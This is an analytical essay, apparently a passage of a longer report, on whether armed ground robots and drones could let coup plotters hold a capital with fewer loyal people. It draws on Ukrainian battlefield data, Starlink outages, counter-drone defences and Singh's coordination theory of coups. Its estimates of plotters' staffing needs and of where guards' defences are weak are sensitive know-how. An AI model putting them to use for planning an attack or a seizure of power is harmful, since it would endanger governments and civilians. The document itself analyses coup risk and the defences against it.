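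Destruction, one of the two causes combined in the 24-hour figure, has become much more common. *Від 15 місій до 3–4*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Texty in August 2026, quotes Andrii Kopach, who commands ground robots in the National Guard's Khartiia corps. He said a robot near Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions, then eight or nine, and now only three or four. The chance of losing a robot on any one mission has therefore risen from about 7 or 8 percent to between 25 and 33 percent. Kopach blames mines and Russian drone crews assigned solely to hunting robots. Most robots manage only 10 to 15 kilometres an hour, and he describes the armed ones as frightening but very slow to arrive.

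*Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre trip. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, another robot took 12 hours to collect a casualty 12 kilometres away and return, an average of two kilometres an hour. A drone hit the robot on the way and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded man survived.

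Ukraine accepts such losses because no one dies when a robot is destroyed. In a capital on the first night of a coup, nobody would have laid mines or assigned drone crews to hunt robots, so the plotters would lose far fewer robots, but the batteries would still run down.

How fast a robot's battery runs down depends on the work. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian unit sent a single Termit robot on 18 trips in a month, and that it was on the move for 88.5 hours. That is about five hours a trip and 12 percent of the month. A robot standing watch at a door uses much less power than one driving through mud, so it could probably go longer between charges.

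Machines that can climb stairs or fly are harder to keep running. Spot, the four-legged robot that American police use, runs for about 90 minutes on a charge. A small indoor drone that flies for 20 minutes would need 72 flights, each with a fresh battery, to watch a corridor for a day.

### Workshops

Robots also need work from mechanics before they reach the front. Kopach said new robots now arrive about 90 percent fitted out for his unit's needs, but its workshop still modifies almost every one. The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters visited the workshop of NC13, the unit that attacked the Kharkiv dugout, and found a cramped garage full of experimental machines. Similar workshops have appeared along the whole 1,200-kilometre front.

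Reloading would matter less in a coup than in a war, because robots at most guard posts might never fire a shot. Crowd control would require more reloading. A drone used over Gaza in 2018 released about ten gas canisters and then had to return for more, which someone had to load.

### Dozens of people behind one assault

In late February 2026, Russian soldiers occupied a school in Kupiansk, stored ammunition there and hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. Kopach planned an attack with ground robots instead. The robots left at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. One fired rockets that drove the Russians away from the windows. Two others then drove up to the building or into it and exploded, setting off the ammunition inside. The school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. One crawled out, and a drone killed him.

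Kopach told Deccan Herald that the drivers and pilots sat in a city far from the front and used relays to carry the video and radio commands.

Khartiia later announced an assault near Kupiansk without infantry, and said around ten Russians had died. This may have been the same attack. According to Khomenko's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*, the corps added that "behind these images are dozens of Khartiia servicemen", and listed planners, reconnaissance personnel, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists.

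So it took dozens of people to defeat about ten. That is more than the eight soldiers at most that NC13's commander says it takes to storm a dugout, but he counts only the people who go in, and an infantry assault also has planners and signallers behind it. Some of Khartiia's dozens probably also supported other operations that day. The number is a poor guide to how many people each robot needs, but it does show how many kinds of work people still have to do in an assault without infantry.

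### Who can switch off the satellites

Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, carries much of the traffic between Ukraine's robots and their operators. Texty attributes part of the advantage Ukraine's ground robots have over Russia's to better communications through Starlink. The Lowy Institute points out that crews still need radio backups and airborne relays for when the signal fails. A relay drone also needs its own battery and crew.

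On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. The head of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front and that combat missions continued without video feeds. SpaceX blamed a fault in its own software.

The restrictions of October 2026 look more deliberate. On the 14th, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their satellite link when they flew fast. An air assault corps near Huliaipole told NV that it had cancelled some missions (*Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives cut-off speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the drone and the unit. Ukraine said that service was back to normal after more than a week (Cirrone, *Ukraine regains critical Starlink service after restrictions disrupt drone operations*,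 2026).

New limits disrupted drone operations again in November. An unnamed Ukrainian official said they affected 10 percent of operations on the first day, 50 percent on the second and all of them on the third, according to 24 Канал's *Зростали протягом 3 днів* (2026). The official presumably meant drones that depend on Starshield.

Accounts differ on who gave the order. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters the October order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military or the president decides any limits, because the US government owns and controls Starshield. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports all three statements. In November,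 SpaceX told Ukraine the problem was technical, according to a Ukrainian diplomat cited in RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026).

Whatever the explanation, Ukrainian commanders couldn't restore the service themselves. Germany pays for it, an American company runs it, and Washington can limit it.

These episodes are evidence about aircraft, since ground robots travelled at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour, well below every reported cut-off speed. But a provider that can cut off fast-moving terminals can presumably cut off stationary ones too. It can also choose which users to cut off. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that SpaceX first introduced speed limits in early 2026 to stop Russian units from guiding drones over Starlink, and that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield.

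Plotters whose robots relied on such a service would therefore need a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign government, to leave them connected. This safeguard is unreliable because the US government might favour the plotters or wait to see who wins, and the provider would have to work out which of an army's terminals the plotters were using.

### Mobile networks

In a city, plotters could use the mobile phone network instead. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled close to them in lorries, and reportedly steered the drones over Russia's own mobile networks. Russia has since shut down mobile internet in many regions, sometimes for days, to stop drones. The shutdowns also interrupt card payments and taxi apps, but a government can order one without sending anybody to look for the robots.

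Mobile networks can also fail without a government order to shut them down. In December 2023 hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Full recovery took about a week. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, phone service faded over several hours as the backup batteries at the masts ran down.

### Robots that need less help

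The best sign that operators may have less to do is the robot that Mukhina described in late November 2026, which drove almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering. This was probably the trial that Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) had reported a month earlier. In that trial, a scanning system first travelled the route and mapped the terrain in three dimensions with a laser. The robot then used its cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles, and chose its own manoeuvres. It drove 93 percent of the 20 kilometres by itself, and an operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres.

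Most routes are harder than that one. Rough ground and barriers currently limit the software to an average of 20 to 30 percent of typical routes, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). In the trial, the operator took over just before dense vegetation.

In a longer test, software from the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore drove robots of the Achilles brigade along a front-line route for 17 hours. Katola notes that the company had called its first combat mission, in the summer, only "maybe" the world's first in an interview published on 11 November. A typical robot survives for a day, and 17 hours is most of that. If software can drive for that long, the operator's attention need no longer limit the length of a trip.

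Software that can keep a robot driving when the link drops also makes the robot less dependent on Starlink, which was one purpose of the Khartiia trial. The software helps less at a guard post, where the operator mainly decides what to do about the people outside.

Kopach told Militarnyi that the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher, and that the eventual goal is for one operator to supervise several vehicles. The trial used only one. Aircraft are further along. According to press reports from 2025, software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer let three people run a group of three drones that would otherwise have needed nine people.

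Automatic battery swapping works in demonstrations. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its humanoid Walker S2 walking to a rack, taking out its own battery and inserting a charged one in about three minutes. This could let it work around the clock in a factory or a border hall. Someone still has to install the rack and keep it powered, and no army has shown a robot changing batteries under field conditions. Mykhailo Fedorov plans to have humanoids change batteries for other robots at the front, but this has not happened yet.

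### Twelve posts for a week

Suppose plotters put a robot at each of 12 posts, such as ministry entrances and road junctions, for seven days, or 168 hours. If each robot needs servicing every 48 hours, as the one at the Ukrainian junction did, the number of visits is

$$12 \times \frac{168}{48} = 42$$

If it needs servicing every 24 hours, which is about as long as most robots last at the front, the number doubles to 84.

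The crew at the junction took its robot away for about four hours each time. At that rate, 42 visits a week, or six a day, would keep one team of mechanics busy around the clock, and 84 would take two teams. Unless the plotters had spare robots, on average one or two of the 12 posts would be empty.

Ukrainian turret operators can watch three or four sectors each, so three operators might cover all 12 posts on a quiet night. If each robot needed its own operator, the posts would need 12 operators. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine used as many operators as drones in its attack on the Russian air bases.

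| Job | Fewest per shift | Most per shift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 3 | 12 | One for every four posts, or one for each post |
| Mechanics | 2 | 4 | One or two teams of two |
| Signallers | 1 | 1 | Assumption |
| Commanders | 1 | 1 | Assumption |
| Total | 7 | 18 | |

With three eight-hour shifts, that comes to between 21 and 54 people. NC13 said that its robot at the junction replaced three to six soldiers, so 12 such robots would replace 36 to 72. In the best case, the support crew is less than a third the size of the force the robots replace, but in the worst case the robots don't reduce the number of people needed. The result depends mostly on how many posts one operator can handle, which would fall if crowds arrived at several posts at once.

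### A capital with mains power

Robots would be much easier to keep running in a peaceful capital than on the Ukrainian front. A fixed gun turret can run on mains electricity and might need a mechanic only when something broke. A wheeled robot can recharge in a ministry's garage. Mechanics can drive to a post in minutes on paved roads. If a visit took one hour instead of four, two mechanics could make all six daily visits in one shift.

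The front-line figures therefore probably overstate the upkeep a robot force would need in a city, at least until someone attacks it. We can only guess by how much, because nobody has publicly run an armed robot force in a capital for a week.

Robots are easier to maintain in a city, but there they rely on the city's services. A robot in a Ukrainian field carries its own battery and often its own satellite terminal. A robot that charges from a ministry's outlets depends on the electricity company, and one that uses the phone network depends on the operator's engineers. Plotters who blacked out a district to silence the government could disable their own robot sentries. They could bring generators, but someone would have to refuel them.

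### Mechanics and engineers who can refuse

Soldiers at a ministry can bring their own food and talk to each other without a network. Plotters who used robots instead would depend on different people, some of them civilians. The mechanic who keeps a turret powered has some control over a weapon, so he may count as a trusted armed participant. An engineer at a phone company has no weapon, but she could matter more than the mechanic if she refused to keep the network running.

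A soldier who walks away leaves a gap at one post, which his comrades may be able to fill. If the only person who can maintain the robots' communications walks away, all 12 posts could fail together. Plotters could reduce that risk by training a second person, but then two people could shut the system down.

Many of these people wouldn't know what they were supporting. According to Russian reports, the drivers of the lorries used in Ukraine's attack on the air bases thought they were delivering wooden cabins. Similarly, a mechanic told to change the batteries of a robot outside the finance ministry might assume it was there for a security alert, and an engineer keeping the phone network running would be doing their usual work. On the first night, their ignorance would help the plotters, as it does when soldiers haven't been told the plan.

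That advantage wouldn't last the week. By the second visit, 24 or 48 hours later, the mechanic would have seen the news, and each remaining visit would be another chance to stay at home or do the job badly. Soldiers guarding a building for a week would have time for second thoughts too, but they are already in place and would keep holding it by doing nothing, while a robot would eventually stop working without its mechanic.

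Support staff might still cooperate. Most people keep doing their jobs during a coup, and phone companies in Myanmar carried out the army's orders for months. Plotters who need only a few mechanics can choose loyal ones. They could also post armed guards in the workshop and the network control room, but then they would need trusted soldiers again.

Suppliers are harder to guard. InternetUA reports that the technology for the unsteered drive came from Apex.AI, a German company, and Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian-Estonian one. Plotters can't order a foreign company's engineers to fix a fault, although a robot that already works may not need their help within a week.

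Refusing may also be easier for a mechanic than for a soldier, who usually has to do it in front of his officer and comrades. A mechanic can report that a part hasn't arrived, and the plotters may need a day to find out whether that is true.

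## How guards and civilians can stop drones and robots

If their mechanics stay home, plotters may lose the use of their robots within days. Guards loyal to the government would have to stop the robots sooner, probably on the first night, and civilians in the street might also try.

### Drone attacks on leaders

In November 2021 three drones carrying explosives flew at the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Security forces shot down two, but the third hit the house and wounded several guards. Kadhimi survived. In August 2018 two drones exploded near a military parade in Caracas while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. His government said that jammers, which drown out a drone's radio signals, had thrown one off course and that the other had hit an apartment building.

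Guards can evidently stop some drones, but numbers work against them. If they stop 90 percent, and each drone's fate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of $n$ drones gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

or 10 percent for one drone, 65 percent for ten and 88 percent for 20. In reality the fates are linked, since one jammer can bring down several drones at once, while a guard with a rifle can aim at only one.

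Guards have an advantage, however, when a machine has to stay in place, because they can keep trying to disable it. One drone may be enough to kill a president, but a robot blocking the door of a ministry has to survive every attempt. If the guards had a 10 percent chance of disabling it each hour, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of lasting a day ($0.9^{24}$).

### What protects an American president

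The US Secret Service's defences against drones are unusually well documented, partly because they failed in July 2024. A gunman flew a drone over the site of Donald Trump's rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, for 11 minutes without the agency detecting it, according to DroneXL's *US Secret Service adopts military grade drones* (2025). He later shot at Trump from a roof.

The Secret Service's counter-drone operator at Butler told a House task force investigating the shooting that he had trained on the system for between 30 minutes and an hour. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed a missed chance to prevent the attack to an inexperienced operator and delayed technical support, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service* coverage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency's agreement with the State Department's protective service on who does what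 dates from 1991. Bedayn (2026), in *GAO finds Secret Service left drone threats unaddressed before Trump assassination attempt*, describes delays in updating the agency's policies on threats.

The Secret Service has improved since then. In December 2025 it jammed a drone and brought it down at a football game in Baltimore that Trump attended, as Chingarande (2026) reports in *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore*. The agency now brings counter-drone systems when the president travels, according to Straight Arrow's *The Secret Service has a new problem*.

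It also keeps small drones in four weatherproof boxes on a building beside the White House. ABC News' *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port* (2026) reports that they carry cameras and no weapons. Trump wants a much grander drone port, and the pictures he has shown include drones armed with missiles. Matt Sloane, whose company makes software for police drones, said that a drone close enough to the White House to need intercepting has "already gotten too far".

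Physically hitting a drone, which officials call kinetic interception, is newer to the Secret Service. Its director, Sean Curran, said in April 2026 that the agency was looking at such methods, "something that we haven't done before" (*Secret Service is embracing new solutions to combat malicious drones, director says*, Nextgov, 2026). *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options* (Brest, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security tested several technologies in November, mainly for kinetic interception.

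Large groups of drones remain a "huge problem" for the Secret Service, according to its deputy director, Matt Quinn, in CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"* (2026). The agency has sent teams to the front in Ukraine, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

A rich country's presidential guard in late 2026 plausibly has detectors, jammers, camera drones and ordinary firearms, but few ways to stop many drones at once. Guards in poorer countries probably have less. A parliament's security service may have little beyond doors, barriers and small arms, and would have to ask the police or the army for jammers.

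### Seven hundred drones at the World Cup

A government with months to prepare can set up counter-drone protection at many sites. At the 2026 football World Cup, all 78 matches in the United States had it, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). Putman (2026) reports in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones around venues, about 20 per match, and seized more than 700.

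The figure of about 44 percent (700 out of 1,600) is a poor estimate of how often the defences would stop an attack. Agents took some drones from people on the ground, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026), and other pilots may have turned back. Most of the pilots were probably hobbyists who weren't trying to get past a jammer.

Guards can also stop an attack by finding the people behind it. That June, the FBI said it had disrupted an alleged plot to use explosive drones against buildings during a martial arts event at the White House. It learned of the plot four days beforehand, and five people were in custody two days after the event.

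### Drones that jammers cannot stop

Jamming can stop machines that need radio. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and jamming was a major reason. Ground robots are vulnerable too, because terrain and plants weaken radio signals near the ground. 24 Канал calls jamming the main obstacle to larger robot assaults.

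Both armies have responded with drones that trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Radar, cameras or microphones may still find the drone. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and can lead searchers back towards the pilot.

With onboard vision, the pilot chooses a target and software follows it on the camera image for the last part of the flight, so jamming that begins near the target comes too late. Some drones look for targets themselves, as Russia's V2U appears to do. Smoke or a target that moves out of sight can still defeat the software.

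Guards have to block or hit drones that use cables or onboard vision, which is probably one reason the Secret Service is now interested in kinetic interception. Cables make drones harder to stop, but a plotter short of trusted people still needs just as many pilots, because each cable normally runs to one pilot. Onboard vision can reduce each pilot's work, but the pilot usually still picks the target and can refuse to do so.

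Giving a drone a live pilot can also create a weakness, because jammers can attack the link between them. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025) cites a Russian blogger close to the Kremlin who reported that developers had modified the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, so that pilots could steer it in real time. In November 2026 Defense Express reported that Ukraine had created a jamming shield over Kyiv against remotely controlled Shaheds.

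### Nets, guns and interceptors

Ukraine and Russia have hung nets over many kilometres of road near the front to catch small drones. Pilots look for gaps in the nets, and both fire and weather damage them. Nets don't stop robots on the ground, such as those that drove up to the Russians in the Kupiansk school. Concrete blocks and a flight of steps will stop most wheeled or tracked robots, and many government buildings have both.

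Soldiers in Ukraine also shoot at small drones with shotguns, usually as a last resort. A slow ground robot is a much easier target. But in a city, missed shots can hit bystanders, and a falling drone may still explode. Washington Examiner's *‘Biggest dilemma’ in homeland counter drone strategy* describes the need to avoid harming bystanders as one of the difficulties, and reports Army Secretary Dan Driscoll's worry about how much territory the United States must defend. A presidential guard has an easier job in that respect, because it protects only a few buildings and one convoy.

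Interceptor drones ram other drones or explode next to them. Ukraine uses interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars against Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands, whereas a Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Interceptors can also hit drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop. But most experience with interceptors comes from chasing large drones across open sky, and catching a small one between office buildings may be harder.

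FPV drones are effective against ground robots. In 2025 Ukrainian troops near Pokrovsk used one to destroy a Russian Courier robot armed with an automatic grenade launcher, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops wipe out Russia's combat robots deployed to critical frontline sector* (2025). But bad weather can ground the drones. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025* (2025) describes Russian soldiers advancing on foot and on motorcycles when Ukrainian drones couldn't fly, and using fog to approach Pokrovsk in light vehicles.

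| Defence | Main use | Main limit | Who probably has it in a capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gives warning | Can miss small or radio-silent drones | Well-funded presidential guards, some police |
| Jamming | Stops radio-controlled machines | Does not stop cable or onboard vision | Well-funded presidential guards, some police |
| Nets and barriers | Protect a fixed place | Leave gaps, and need time to put up | Barriers almost everywhere, nets rarely |
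| Gunfire | Stops ground robots and single drones | Endangers bystanders, one target at a time | Any armed guard |
| Interceptor drones | Stop drones of any guidance type | Need trained crews and enough interceptors | Countries at war, a few others |
| Cutting a network | Disconnects many machines at once | Does not affect machines with their own links | Ministries and phone companies |

To switch off a phone network, guards normally need a minister's order and a company that obeys it, and satellite links may be outside the government's control. Switching off mobile data can also hurt the defence. Lee Jae-myung used a livestream to call citizens to the South Korean parliament in 2024, and a shutdown aimed at drones would have cut off his stream too.

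### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots and no infantry. According to Defense Express, 18 robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. Each anti-tank launcher fires once, so those 18 robots had 36 shots in total.

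The target was a Russian motor rifle division. According to 24 Канал, Russian sources say they stopped the robots with many FPV drones and with explosives dropped from the air. The figures come from the Russian side, which claims to have won, but Axe, who writes for a Ukrainian outlet, also thinks the Russian drones won.

The attack shows that an army can send a platoon of armed machines at an enemy without risking any infantry, and that defenders can beat such a platoon with machines of their own. Axe considers the defeat unimportant because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and can keep trying until an attack succeeds. That is reasonable in a long war, but plotters are unlikely to have tens of thousands of robots and may not get a second chance after a failed assault.

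But a presidential guard is also much weaker than the Russian defenders near Lyman, who had drone crews ready and years of practice. The drones beside the White House carry only cameras. Guards with rifles and a jammer might do much worse against 28 armed robots, unless an army unit with FPV drones came to help.

### Burning cars in Los Angeles

Civilians have stopped unarmed machines many times. On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people slashed the tyres of Waymo driverless taxis, smashed their windows and set at least five on fire. Waymo stopped serving the area. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo taxi. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

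These cars were easy targets because they were unaccompanied and their makers had designed them to stop rather than hit someone. Guarding an unarmed robot ties up people. When New York's police tried a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, they had officers accompany it.

An armed robot can hurt people before they reach it, and one that carries explosives is dangerous even after they disable it. Attacking one is more like attacking a tank than disabling a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on it. In Budapest in 1956, Hungarians destroyed Soviet tanks with petrol bombs, but about 2,500 Hungarians died and the uprising failed. People also cannot reach a drone overhead to put a cone on it.

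If an armed robot's operator won't fire on civilians, a crowd can surround it almost as easily as a taxi. People may also be more willing to wreck a robot than to attack a young conscript, because nobody is inside, but they could be shot if they misjudge the operator. Wrecking a robot also can't persuade it to change sides, as unarmed resistance has persuaded soldiers to do.

### Who has the advantage in a capital

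Plotters can choose when to attack and send all their machines at one building, while guards have to be ready every night. Surprise helped Ukraine reach Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries, although Russia had some of the world's most extensive air defences.

Loyal guards have advantages that soldiers in a trench usually lack. Their buildings have walls, locks and a few known entrances. Mains power can run detectors and jammers for weeks, with generators as a backup. The government can legally close the airspace and order phone companies to cut a connection, and reinforcements may be minutes away.

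The balance between attackers and guards therefore depends on what the plotters want. Surprise and large numbers of drones matter most in an attack meant to kill one person, because only one drone may need to get through. If the plotters have to hold a building, the guards have time to recover, call for help and attack the machines again. In Haiti, security forces and private contractors used drones against gangs. Human Rights Watch documented over a thousand people killed in these operations between March 2025 and January 2026, according to *Media Monitor*. The gangs still held most of the capital at the end of that period.

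### When the plotters control the defences

All of this assumes the guards want to stop the machines. In Niger in 2023, the presidential guard carried out the coup. Guards who joined a plot could switch off the detectors or tell everyone else that the drones overhead were friendly.

In a self-coup, the leader already controls most of the state's defences. The army's drones would be on the list of permitted aircraft, and a parliament's guards might have neither the equipment nor clear authority to stop them. The leader could also order phone companies to keep the robots connected.

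The people who run those defences can still delay a flight. On the night of South Korea's martial law, special forces helicopters needed permission to enter the restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command held them back for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. Lawmakers used the time to reach the chamber. Drones flying for President Yoon would have needed the same permission, unless he had given control of the airspace to someone who would approve flights without asking their purpose.

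Spreading counter-drone equipment among several agencies makes that kind of control harder. The head of the White House World Cup task force told ABC News that a recent law lets American local police use counter-drone equipment after FBI training. In a self-coup, officers who answer to a mayor would therefore have some of the jammers. Using them against federal drones might be illegal, and each police chief would have to decide whose orders to follow.

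## Visible soldiers as evidence that the army has agreed

A police chief or battalion commander choosing sides on the night of a coup usually can't see what the rest of the armed forces are doing. Naunihal Singh, the political scientist who criticised the Turkish plotters' use of television, has built a theory of coups around this problem. If he is right, soldiers who block roads and guard doors also give other officers a reason to think the army is going along with the plot.

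### Making a fact

In Singh's account, most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war, so they support whichever side they expect to win, even if they would prefer the other. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of an unresolved coup, haunts military officers.

A coup can succeed because officers expect it to. If enough of them believe the plotters' premature claim of victory, they join or stop resisting, and the claim becomes true. Singh calls this "making a fact". *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined the plotters.

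Each officer also has to believe that the other officers believe the announcement, because those officers' choices will decide who wins. The announcement has to become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh draws heavily on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

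Private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge. Suppose a colonel texts a colleague, "I'll join if you do", and the colleague answers yes. The colleague doesn't know whether his answer arrived, so he can't be sure the colonel will move. If the colonel confirms, he can't be sure his confirmation arrived. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* presents a theorem by Halpern and Moses that generals who attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. No number of messages can create that knowledge if there is no limit on how long a message may take to arrive.

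A live broadcast avoids most of this difficulty, because officers hear it at the same moment and can assume that others are listening. Soldiers in a public square can have a similar effect, because an officer who sees them around the parliament at noon knows that thousands of other people can see them too. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) analyses attacks that succeed only if every attacker moves early enough. Its results depend on what the attackers commonly know, whatever technology they use to learn it, which suggests that soldiers in a square could partly replace a broadcast.

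### Battles and elections

Singh sets his theory against two older ones. The first treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates this view with Luttwak. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country rather than ruin it, so they hold back, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. This would explain why most coups kill few people.

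In the other theory, a coup is like an election in which officers back the side they agree with. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 was the country's last ballot, "held only among the generals". Singh rejects this view because most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Those interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, since an officer may prefer to remember that he was protecting his soldiers, not backing a cause that later looked bad.

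If a coup is a coordination game rather than a battle, a robot's value depends on what officers conclude when they see it as well as on its firepower.

### Success and rank

The main statistical evidence in Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is a list of all 471 coup attempts he could find between 1950 and 2000. Singh counted an attempt as successful if the plotters displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different (quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, 2016). By that test, 238 attempts succeeded, just over half.

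Singh sorted the coup attempts by the rank of their leaders. Attempts from the top were usually led by generals, those from the middle by majors or colonels, and those from the bottom by captains or soldiers of lower rank. He found that attempts with higher-ranking leaders were more likely to succeed.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in their own list of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 percent. These categories reflect political position rather than rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel in both his Egyptian coups, but Albrecht and colleagues count him as an outsider in 1952 and an insider in 1954, when he sat in the ruling junta.

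Singh's explanation is that a general has the connections and influence to convince other officers that the outcome is settled. Sutton objects that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons. Singh can reply that colonels and majors, not generals, directly command the fighting units. But a general can order several colonels to move at once, so the figures on rank are consistent with both explanations.

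Visible soldiers are weaker evidence that the army has agreed when no senior officer stands with them. In April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó appeared in a dawn video with soldiers and armoured vehicles behind him and called for an uprising, which failed. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups*, Singh said that these low-ranking soldiers didn't carry much weight and that Guaidó needed a senior officer at his side.

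### Ghana and Moscow

Singh and his associates spent about 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, and he closely studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. In April 1967 a lieutenant with about 120 men tried to overthrow Ghana's military government. The plotters controlled enough information to create what Singh calls a "fog of coup", and senior officers hesitated to oppose them. The attempt collapsed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters.

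Singh thinks the plotters' near success supports his theory. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks it shows that loyalty defeated messaging. Both may be right, because a small force made the army's leaders hesitate, but only until someone tested how much support the force had.

The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow is harder to explain if coups are battles, because the stronger side lost. The plotters began with the support of the military leadership. Boris Yeltsin's camp spread exaggerated reports that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters, who began to doubt that their troops would obey an order to attack the parliament. Their doubt was reasonable, because several commanders had refused to take part. The refusals also fit the theory that coups work like elections, because the head of the Alpha Group gave a political reason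 for withdrawing.

### One officer's choice

A small game makes the logic easier to see. Suppose an officer rates the possible outcomes like this:

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | 2 | −10 |
| Officer stays out | −2 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic. A failed plotter may go to prison for life, while an officer who stayed out of a successful coup may only lose a promotion. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability $p$ of succeeding, joining is better when

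$$2p - 10(1-p) > -2p$$

which simplifies to $p > 10/14$, or about 71 percent. Even odds aren't enough. A milder penalty for failure would lower the threshold: at −4 instead of −10, the officer would join at anything above 50 percent.

Each officer does better by joining a coup if they all expect each other to join, because it is then almost certain to succeed, and better by staying out if they all expect each other to stay out. The same army, with the same weapons and political opinions, can therefore either join or stay out.

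Suppose the officer first gives the coup even odds of success, then sees a battalion on the main square. He judges that a battalion is twice as likely to turn out if the coup is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. His estimate of the chance of success rises to 67 percent, which is not quite enough for him to join. When a second battalion arrives under a different commander, the odds double again to four to one, or 80 percent, and he joins.

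This assumes the two commanders decided independently. If the second brought his battalion out only because he saw the first do so, its presence adds less information. An officer who doesn't know that may still treat the second battalion as independent evidence, which is one way a bluff can grow.

### What robots in the street would show

A battalion in the square shows that hundreds of people who could have refused to bring it there did not. This is weaker evidence of support for the coup than it looks, because soldiers may follow an order to deploy without knowing the plan, as many did in Seoul and Istanbul. Whether they stay is more informative, because by dawn they have seen the crowd and probably the news. Those who are still there have at least chosen not to leave.

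Two hundred robots in a city square show that somebody controls them. Operators, mechanics and a commander have also chosen to take part, but an officer watching the square can't see or count them. If one control room runs all the robots, he learns about only one commander's decision, however many robots he sees.

| What the officer sees | Commanders who have decided | His estimate of success |
|---|---|---|
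| Nothing yet | None | 50% |
| One battalion | 1 | 67% |
| Two battalions with separate commanders | 2 | 80% |
| Three battalions with separate commanders | 3 | 89% |
| 200 robots run from one control room | 1 | 67% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the choice made by the robots' commander is as strong a sign of other officers' views as a battalion commander's would be. It could be a weak sign if the plotters picked him for his loyalty to them.

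Robots would also hide their operators' doubts. In Moscow, tank crews turned their turrets away from the parliament, which showed everyone watching that the plotters were losing control of their troops. With robots there instead, reluctant operators could have argued with their superiors for hours without anyone outside knowing. A robot force is therefore poor evidence that people have agreed, but it could make a weak plot look solid for longer.

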